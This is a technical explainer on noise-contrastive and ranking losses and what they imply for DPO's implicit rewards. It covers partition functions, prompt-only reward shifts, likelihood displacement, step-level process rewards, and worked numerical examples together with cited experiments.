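# When contrastive training recovers absolute likelihoods, and what this means for implicit rewards in direct preference optimization

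## Background on contrastive estimation and preference training

Contrastive training fits a model by having it distinguish some samples from others, such as real sentences from artificial ones or responses that people preferred from ones they rejected. Researchers developed it for models whose probabilities are impractical to compute directly. Some contrastive losses recover the probability of each outcome, while others recover only how outcomes compare with one another and leave a constant undetermined. The difference matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training language models on human preferences, because DPO compares responses in pairs and the preferred responses often become less probable during training.

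### Scores and the partition function

Take a function $s(y)$ that gives every possible outcome $y$ a score, higher for more plausible outcomes. The exponential $\exp(s(y))$ is always positive, as a probability should be, but nothing makes these values add up to one. Such a function is an unnormalized model. Much of the literature works with the negative of the score, the energy, and speaks of energy-based models; Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat most of machine learning in these terms. Turning scores into probabilities takes a division by the partition function, the sum over all outcomes:

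$$p(y)=\frac{\exp(s(y))}{Z_s},\qquad Z_s=\sum_{y'}\exp(s(y')).$$

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and only four responses exist.

| Response | Score $s$ | $\exp(s)$ | Probability | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 2 | 7.39 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| It is Canberra. | 1 | 2.72 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| Sydney. | 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| I don't know. | −1 | 0.37 | 0.032 | −3.44 |
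| Sum | | 11.48 | 1.000 | |

The last column gives the log-density, the logarithm of the probability. In every row it equals the score minus 2.44, where 2.44 is the logarithm of the partition function $Z_s$. The difference between two log-densities therefore equals the difference between the two scores, and we can compute it without knowing $Z_s$. A single response's score does not determine its log-density unless we also know $Z_s$, because adding 3 to all four scores raises $Z_s$ from 11.48 to about 230 but leaves every probability unchanged.

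The sum is easy to compute for four responses. But a language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of exactly 100 tokens. Each prompt also has its own sum. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, write the conditional model as $\exp(s(x,y))/Z(x)$, where $x$ is the input, and point out that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit it, needs the partition function or its derivatives at each training step. Dai and Du show that a step of maximum likelihood raises the scores of the real data and lowers the scores of samples from the model itself. Drawing those samples from an unnormalized model usually takes a slow iterative procedure, so training is still slow when samples replace the sum.

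### Estimation by classification

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), proposed by Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), replaces the sum with a classification problem. It trains a classifier to distinguish real samples from samples drawn from a noise distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate. If half the samples are real and a perfect classifier gives a certain response an 80 percent chance of being real, then the real data produce that response four times as often as the noise does. If the response has probability 0.05 under the noise, we can therefore calculate that its probability under the data is 0.2 without computing the sum.

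In NCE, the classifier is not a separate network. Its output is a fixed function of the model's score and the known noise probability, so improving the classifier improves the model. The unknown normalizing constant becomes one more trainable parameter. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, explain that maximum likelihood cannot treat the constant this way, because a free constant could scale up the probability assigned to every point and increase the likelihood without limit. In the classification problem, scaling up these probabilities also makes the classifier more likely to label noise samples as data, which raises the loss on those samples.

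This form, which judges one sample at a time, is binary NCE. Ranking NCE, also known as InfoNCE, mixes one real sample with $K$ noise samples and trains the model to pick out the real one. The model's probability for each candidate is a softmax in which the candidate's weight, its exponentiated score divided by its noise probability, is divided by the sum of the weights of all $K+1$ candidates. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so ranking NCE needs no normalizer. This is useful for conditional models, where, as Dai and Du note, binary NCE would need a separate constant for each input. However, the optimum of the ranking loss leaves that constant undetermined, while the binary loss can fix it.

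### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Preference data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator liked less (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from them one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference:

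$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function. A reward advantage of 2 gives an 88 percent chance of winning. The right-hand side is a softmax over two candidates, so it has the same blind spot as ranking NCE. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no preference probability, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The name for such a constant in what follows is a prompt-only shift.

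Before DPO, the standard recipe had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model to the preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model (the "policy", $\pi$) for high reward. Reward alone is a dangerous target, because a fitted reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything it was trained on. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model from which preference training starts:

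$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number $\beta>0$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes departure from the reference.

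This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix a prompt and write out both terms as one sum over responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Since $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

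This is almost a KL divergence, except that the expression under the fraction bar is positive without summing to one. It is an unnormalized model. Dividing it by its own sum gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

We can rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same solution with Lagrange multipliers and identifies it as a conditional energy-based model. The reward is the negative energy, and the reference model is the base distribution that the energy reweights.

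The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all responses, so nobody can evaluate this formula exactly for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in reverse. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model for a preferred and a rejected response. Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable model $\pi_\theta$, and fitting it to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

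$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

Training with DPO requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, which largely explains its popularity. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it.

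The quantity that appears twice in the loss is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. Later, the reward is positive for responses that have become more likely than under the reference model and negative for those that have become less likely. A preferred response therefore has a negative implicit reward exactly when its probability is lower than at the start of training.

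### Two normalizers

The derivation involves two sums over all responses, and it is easy to take one for the other.

The policy normalizer, $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all finite responses. For Transformer language models, which DPO ordinarily trains, it equals one for any weights, and therefore throughout training. A softmax layer normalizes the next-token probabilities over the vocabulary, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the symbol that ends the text. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) show in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that softmax at every step does not by itself guarantee a total of one over finite texts. They construct a small recurrent network whose chance of stopping is never zero but shrinks so fast that all finite texts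 together have a probability of only about 0.70; the rest belongs to texts that never end. They also prove that this cannot happen with Transformer language models.

The reward normalizer $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model, and it can be any positive number. A second toy example, with $\beta=1$ and made-up rewards, illustrates both points.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | True reward $r$ | $\pi^*$ | Implicit reward of $\pi^*$ |
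|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.50 | 2 | 0.655 | 0.27 |
| It is Canberra. | 0.20 | 2 | 0.262 | 0.27 |
| Sydney. | 0.20 | 0 | 0.035 | −1.73 |
| I don't know. | 0.10 | 1 | 0.048 | −0.73 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.000 | |

Here $Z(x)$ is 5.64 and its logarithm is 1.73, while the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.73. This leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so "Canberra." beats "Sydney." by 2 in both columns, but it can change their signs. "I don't know." has a positive true reward and a negative implicit reward. The optimal policy makes it less likely than it was under the reference model, because its reward is low compared with what the reference model already achieves. Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies $Z(x)$ by about 22,000 but doesn't change $\pi^*$ or the implicit rewards.

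DPO never computes $Z(x)$. It could not do so from its data, which record who won each comparison and contain no reward values to average. There is nonetheless an exact link between the two sums. Put the implicit reward into the formula for $Z(x)$ in place of the true one, and the exponential undoes the logarithm:

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1.$$

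Rafailov and colleagues observe that, among reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, DPO uses the only one whose normalizer equals one.

Papers that build on DPO do not always make this distinction. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the implicit reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, which keeps the reward normalizer even though the ratio uses the trained policy. As a definition, this is circular because $Z(x)$ depends on the reward being defined, and adding any function of the prompt alone to one solution gives another. The extra term cancels in the loss, but including it wrongly suggests that the trained model has an unknown constant of its own. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses cleaner notation, with $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the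 equation relating the true reward to the optimal policy but not in the implicit reward of the trainable policy.

### The falling probability of preferred responses

DPO often makes the preferred responses it trains on less likely, which is the opposite of what one would expect. This is called likelihood displacement, and Fisch and colleagues describe cases in which the probability of preferred responses approaches zero.

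The loss permits this because, as *MaPPO (2025)* observes, minimizing it only widens the gap between the two responses. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model assigns log-densities of −50 to the preferred response and −52 to the rejected one. Training might move them to −40 and −70, which gives implicit rewards of 1.0 and −1.8. It might also move them to −60 and −90, which gives implicit rewards of −1.0 and −3.8. In both cases the margin is 2.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.06. But in the second case the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, and because probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by both responses moves to text outside the pair.

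The probability of the preferred response can fall during DPO training, even though the policy's normalizer equals one throughout. The theory of contrastive estimation suggests that a missing constant may be the cause, since ranking losses leave a constant undetermined and the derivation of DPO drops the term $\beta\log Z(x)$. If so, estimating $Z(x)$ or using a loss closer to binary NCE should prevent the fall. But because the policy is already normalized, it is unclear whether a missing constant explains the fall and, if it does, which quantity it is missing from.

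## Deciding which quantity has to be right

An undetermined constant causes problems only when someone uses a quantity that includes it. People use three kinds of quantity after preference training, and a given loss can make one correct but leave another wrong.

| Quantity | What it measures | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference, $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ | How much better one response is than another to the same prompt | Ranking candidates; labeling new preference pairs |
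| Log-density, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | How likely the model is to write the response | Keeping good answers likely |
| Reward level, $r(x,y)$ on one scale for all prompts | How good a response is, whatever its prompt | Thresholds; choosing training data from many prompts |

Reward differences are enough to rank candidate responses, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. But a threshold rule such as "discard every response with a reward below 1" is sensible only if a reward of 1 means the same thing for every prompt.

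### What comparisons leave open

*Direct Preference Optimization* defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$ for some function $f$. A reward function and all its shifted versions therefore form a class. The paper proves two lemmas about what the members of a class have in common.

Equivalent rewards, which differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, give the same preferences because $f(x)$ cancels in the reward difference that determines the Bradley-Terry probability. Having annotators rank more than two responses does not determine $f(x)$ either. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, each factor is a softmax over the responses still to be placed, so $\exp(f(x))$ cancels from every factor.

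Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. Because a policy's probabilities sum to one, the shift raises the KL-penalized objective by the same amount for every policy:

$$J_{r'}(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\big[r(x,y)+f(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=J_r(\pi)+f(x).$$

Whichever policy maximizes $J_r$ therefore maximizes $J_{r'}$ as well.

By the lemma on preferences, any set of within-prompt comparisons has the same likelihood under every reward in a class. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind therefore cannot identify the reward level, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also points out. They can identify reward differences, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing and so each exact preference probability corresponds to exactly one difference. For a reward learned by picking an expert's response out of a set, *IR³* (2026)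 proves that a change to the reward leaves all the probabilities the same if and only if it is a prompt-only shift. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) calls this ambiguity "gauge freedom", a physics term for a change of description with no observable effect.

The implicit reward has a definite level because it is the only member of its equivalence class whose normalizer equals one. But this level comes from the policy's normalization, and annotators supplied no information about it.

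### Three responses, worked through

Let a prompt have three possible responses, A, B and C, and let $\beta=1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$ | $\pi^*$ | Log-density | Implicit reward $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.182 | −1.705 | −0.788 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 4 = 1.386 | 1.2 | 0.545 | −0.606 | 0.598 |
| C | 0.3 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.273 | −1.299 | −0.095 |
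| Sum | 1.0 | | 2.2 | 1.000 | | |

The fourth column sums to the reward normalizer, $Z=2.2$, and dividing the column by 2.2 gives the optimal policy. The implicit reward is $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which for B is $\log(0.545/0.3)=0.598$. In every row it is lower than the reward by $\log Z=0.788$. People prefer B to A 80 percent of the time, B to C 67 percent, and C to A 67 percent, and both reward columns give these percentages.

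Adding 5 to every reward also raises $\log Z$ by 5, to 5.788, so $\pi^*$ and the implicit rewards do not change. For example, the implicit reward of A is still $5-5.788=-0.788$. A prompt whose answers are all excellent can therefore have the same implicit rewards as one whose answers are all poor.

Ranking responses to different prompts by implicit reward can reverse their order by true reward. Suppose all three responses to another prompt have a true reward of 5. Then $\log Z=5$, the optimal policy equals the reference model, and every implicit reward is zero. Response B above has an implicit reward of 0.598, so it would outrank all three even though its true reward is only 1.386.

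Response C shows something about log-densities. It beats A two times out of three, yet the optimal policy lowers its probability from 0.3 to 0.273, because its reward is below $\log Z$. A response that wins a comparison can lose probability even at the exact solution with every reward difference correct. (Had annotators compared only A with B, the data would not have constrained C at all.)

The sizes of the reward differences also matter, though a ranking test does not measure them. Doubling the rewards to (0, 2.773, 1.386) preserves their order but changes the optimal policy to (0.063, 0.750, 0.188). Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by $c$ at a fixed $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so two reward models that rank every pair the same way can still lead to different policies.

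### What a missing level costs

The true reward and the implicit one differ by $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average that lies between the mean and the highest reward of the reference model's responses (0.624 and 1.386 in the example). An implicit reward is therefore roughly a response's reward minus the typical reward of the reference model's responses to that prompt.

Reinforcement learning pipelines often make a similar subtraction on purpose. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that earlier work normalized rewards to average zero for each prompt, and that without a baseline like this the gradient estimates can have high variance. By the lemma on optimal policies, this centering does not change which policy is best.

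Centering makes selection worse when the reward has to select data across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores and measured the quality of the selected set with separate human ratings. One pool held 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset with four responses each, rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, while selecting by raw scores from six explicit reward models gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33. They then centered each score by subtracting the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved every within-prompt ranking but lowered the selected set's average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop removed about three quarters of that model's advantage over random selection.

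Most of the possible improvement would also have come from correcting the levels. A better division of places among prompts, with the order of responses within each prompt unchanged, could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points to the raw selections. Correcting the order after that could have added only about 0.05 points.

Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences alone, and two of these three had the largest losses under centering. Their raw scores evidently contained useful information about levels, even though their training loss did not constrain levels. An explicit reward model scores every prompt with the same network, and the levels it produces may follow quality, though the loss does not guarantee this. The policy's normalization sets the level of an implicit reward, so that level is not free to follow quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test implicit rewards,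 but judging from the formula, these should behave like the centered scores.

Learning levels reliably takes a different kind of data, such as absolute ratings. In another experiment, the same researchers trained otherwise identical models on absolute ratings, with or without a term that matched each prompt's mean score to its mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 percent of pairs correct against 75.3), but the models trained with it selected a set rated 0.118 points higher. This selection advantage disappeared when the researchers assigned the mean ratings to the wrong prompts.

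How much this matters depends on what the selection is for. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in ratings is between prompts, and centering led to fewer selections from the prompts with the best answers. Someone who wants an even spread of prompts in a training set might accept that.

### Ranking well without answering well

The implicit reward can be computed for any model trained with DPO by running the reference model as well, which makes it a convenient way to score responses. In best-of-N sampling, one samples several responses to a prompt, computes $\hat r$ for each and keeps the response with the highest value. The missing level doesn't affect this choice because the candidates share a prompt.

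However, a model whose implicit reward ranks responses correctly may still rarely generate a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. Multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by that factor and renormalizing produces such a model. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 148. If correct responses started with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the model would still almost never generate one, even though its implicit reward separates them perfectly from incorrect responses.

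Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph, one a valid Hamiltonian cycle and the other invalid. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex once and returns to the start, and is easy to check but hard to find. On new graphs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than an explicit reward model's (98.0 percent). The same model generated no valid cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

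The model in that task could not generate solutions to begin with, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) found a case in which an existing ability declined. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems with several losses, then used the implicit rewards to choose among solutions from three other models. The version trained with DPO was the best scorer, and the solutions it chose had an average accuracy of 50.4 percent. But its accuracy when solving MATH-500 problems itself fell from 45.2 percent before training to 25.8 percent. KTO, a loss that uses individually labeled responses, produced the worst scorer and the only version that improved at solving the problems, reaching 46.6 percent.

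The missing reward level cannot have caused the decline, because it does not appear in the probabilities from which the model samples. The problem is in the log-densities, and a ranking test would not have detected it.

### Scores for single steps

Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in process rewards, which score each step of a solution and so help locate mistakes. Labels for single steps are expensive, so they proposed training on whole responses and then computing the log-ratio for partial ones.

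The justification is a short calculation. Let $p$ be a prefix (the first part of a response) and $c$ a continuation of it. Average the ratio of the two models' probabilities over the reference model's continuations of $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,p)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(p,c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p,c\mid x)}\right]=\frac{\pi_\theta(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid x)}\sum_c\pi_\theta(c\mid x,p)=\frac{\pi_\theta(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid x)}.$$

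The ratio inside the average is $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Taking $\beta\log$ of both sides shows that the log-ratio of a prefix is a soft average of the implicit rewards of its possible completions. This value is a natural measure of how promising the prefix is, and the score of a step is the change in it when the model adds the step.

With an empty prefix, the value is zero for every prompt, whether the problem is easy or nearly hopeless. The prefix value therefore measures progress relative to the start and does not measure the chance of success. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores this missing level with a separate estimate when updating the reward model during reinforcement learning. It estimates the share $\mu(x)$ of sampled answers to a prompt that are correct and adds $\log\big(\mu(x)/(1-\mu(x))\big)$ to the score before comparing it with the label.

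Rewards for individual steps are more ambiguous than rewards for whole responses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behavior alone identifies rewards in sequential problems only up to a function of the state, however rich the data. For text, the state is the prefix. For any function $\Phi$ of the prefix that is zero for finished responses, we can add $\Phi$ of the new prefix to each step's reward and subtract $\Phi$ of the old one. Over a whole response, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$. This changes the step rewards without changing the reward differences between complete responses to the same prompt.

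Gao and colleagues argue that log-ratio step scores are unreliable because training constrains only the total over a response, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens fit the same outcomes. Yuan and colleagues' identity still holds exactly, but it averages the model's own implicit rewards over all continuations, most of which were never scored during training. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on prefixes directly. Their method divides each prefix's log-ratio by the prefix's length and fits the result to the final outcome, correct or incorrect.

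They tested the method on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first faulty step in a solution. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones) was 39.1, compared with 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy loss. The gain was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.6, compared with 42.4 for DPO and 42.2 for cross-entropy. Best-of-N selection with the larger model hardly changed, at 46.8 percent compared with 46.7 for both older methods, so the improvement in step scores would not have been visible from ranking whole responses.

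Of the two older losses, cross-entropy gives each response its own target, correct or incorrect, whereas DPO constrains only the differences between responses. If DPO's main problem were that it leaves the absolute level of whole responses unconstrained, cross-entropy should find faulty steps much better. It did slightly worse than DPO on three of the four models tested and slightly better on one. Supervising the prefixes helped on all four, although the new method also divides by length and adds a margin, which may account for part of the gain.

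### How well implicit rewards generalize

Tests of reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a shift that depends only on the prompt changes both rewards equally and cannot affect accuracy. Knowing $Z(x)$ exactly would therefore not fix low accuracy in implicit rewards.

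The early evidence came from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). They trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one preference dataset at a time. On held-out data from the same dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90 percent of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

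Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, while an explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment counts against another conjecture, that an implicit reward model has the harder job because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them.

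In the simplest case, every response is a single token and training adjusts only the output layer, which has one weight vector per token. The softmax normalizer cancels between the two responses in the DPO loss, so an update changes only the vectors of the two tokens compared. For two tokens that never appeared in training, the difference in log-probability does not change, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 percent throughout training, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are suitable.

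With real models the effect can be worse than a tie. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time. Training had raised the implicit reward for agreement in the original wording but lowered it for agreement in the paraphrases.

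Larger experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets. In the table, "reworded" covers paraphrases and translations of the chat responses, as well as a second set of mathematics problems and solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Reworded | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
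| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward is clearly worse when the wording changes, but it was 10 points better when chat-trained models had to judge mathematics and code. The earlier conclusion that implicit rewards generalize worse is therefore too broad, and Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal. To check whether the reference model was responsible, they also trained implicit rewards without it, and the gap remained.

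Labeling fresh samples for another round of training means scoring new wording. Lin and colleagues tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model that had a win rate of 10.1 percent against GPT-4 after an initial round of DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9 percent when they used an explicit reward model to choose the preferred responses, and to 11.1 percent when they used the implicit reward.

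## Checking what a contrastive loss can recover

Which quantities a model can learn depends first on its loss, and a short calculation on paper settles the matter before anyone trains anything. Every contrastive loss trains a classifier whose outputs are a function of the model's scores. The test has two parts:

1. Write the best possible classifier in terms of the true probabilities, set the model's classifier equal to it, and solve for the scores. The solution is what the loss recovers.
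2. Look for changes to the scores that leave every output of the model's classifier the same. The loss cannot detect such changes, so the data cannot rule them out. A prompt-only shift in Bradley-Terry rewards is one example.

The first part relies on the fact that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is lowest on average when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. Reaching that optimum requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the solution. The second part needs neither assumption, because two sets of scores that give the same classifier outputs have the same loss on every dataset.

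### Binary NCE and its constant

Let $p_d$ be the data distribution and $p_n$ the noise distribution, with $K$ noise samples for each real one. Real and noise copies of an outcome $y$ then occur in the ratio $p_d(y)$ to $Kp_n(y)$, so the best classifier is

$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{p_d(y)}{p_d(y)+Kp_n(y)}.$$

The model's classifier has the same form, with $\exp(s(y)+c)$ in place of the unknown $p_d(y)$. Here $s(y)$ is the score and $c$ is a trainable number that should end up at minus the log of the partition function. Written as log-odds, the two classifiers agree when

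$$s(y)+c-\log p_n(y)-\log K=\log p_d(y)-\log p_n(y)-\log K.$$

At the optimum, then, the classifier's log-odds are the log data density minus the log noise density, apart from the known $\log K$. The noise terms are the same on both sides, which leaves $s(y)+c=\log p_d(y)$. For the second part of the test, add a constant to $s+c$. All the log-odds change, so binary NCE leaves no shift free. (A constant can still move from $s$ to $c$ if the score network has an adjustable output bias, but this doesn't affect their sum, which is the model's log-density.)

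Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that this optimum is unique when the noise distribution gives nonzero probability to everything the data distribution does. Training doesn't force the model's probabilities to sum to one, but they do at the optimum because they equal the true probabilities there.

The four answers about Australia's capital show how the constant is learned. Their scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the correct $c$ is −2.44. Suppose the real data follow the probabilities these give, the noise produces each answer a quarter of the time, and $K=1$. The table holds the scores fixed and varies only $c$.

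| $c$ | Sum of $\exp(s+c)$ | Binary NCE loss (lower is better) | Average of $s+c$ on real data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.44 | 0.37 | 1.36 | −1.95 |
| −2.44 | 1.00 | 1.16 | −0.95 |
| −1.44 | 2.72 | 1.35 | 0.05 |

The last column, which maximum likelihood would maximize, keeps rising with $c$, while the binary loss is lowest at the correct value. Setting the derivative of the binary loss with respect to $c$ to zero gives

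$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_d}\big[P(\text{noise}\mid y)\big]=K\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\big[P(\text{real}\mid y)\big],$$

which requires the two kinds of mistake to balance. In the example both sides are 0.39 at the correct $c$. When $c$ is one too high, the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.59, so a training step lowers $c$.

Maximum likelihood can learn the constant if the objective includes a penalty on the total. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the sum of $\exp(s+c)$ from the average log-density and adds one. This gives −1.32, −0.95 and −1.67 for the three rows of the table, so the objective is highest at the correct constant. For any fixed scores, the best $c$ makes this objective equal to the true log-likelihood. The sum over all outcomes remains but is no longer inside a logarithm, so samples from a simpler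 distribution give unbiased estimates of the objective's gradient. For conditional models, the method trains a second function to predict each input's log partition function.

### Where the scale comes from

Binary NCE can determine the model's normalizing constant because the noise probabilities already sum to one. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) compares NCE with an older technique, reverse logistic regression. That technique takes samples from several distributions with unknown normalizing constants and trains a classifier to tell which distribution each sample came from. Multiplying all the constants by the same number leaves the classifier unchanged, so the technique recovers only their ratios unless the user fixes one of them. NCE is the case with two distributions where the noise distribution's constant is known to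 be one.

If the stated noise probabilities were all three times too large, the classifier could still be perfect, but $\exp(s+c)$ would be three times the data probability for every outcome. Martino also shows that, with the scores held fixed, NCE gives the same estimate of the partition function as optimal bridge sampling, a standard method for estimating normalizing constants from samples of two distributions.

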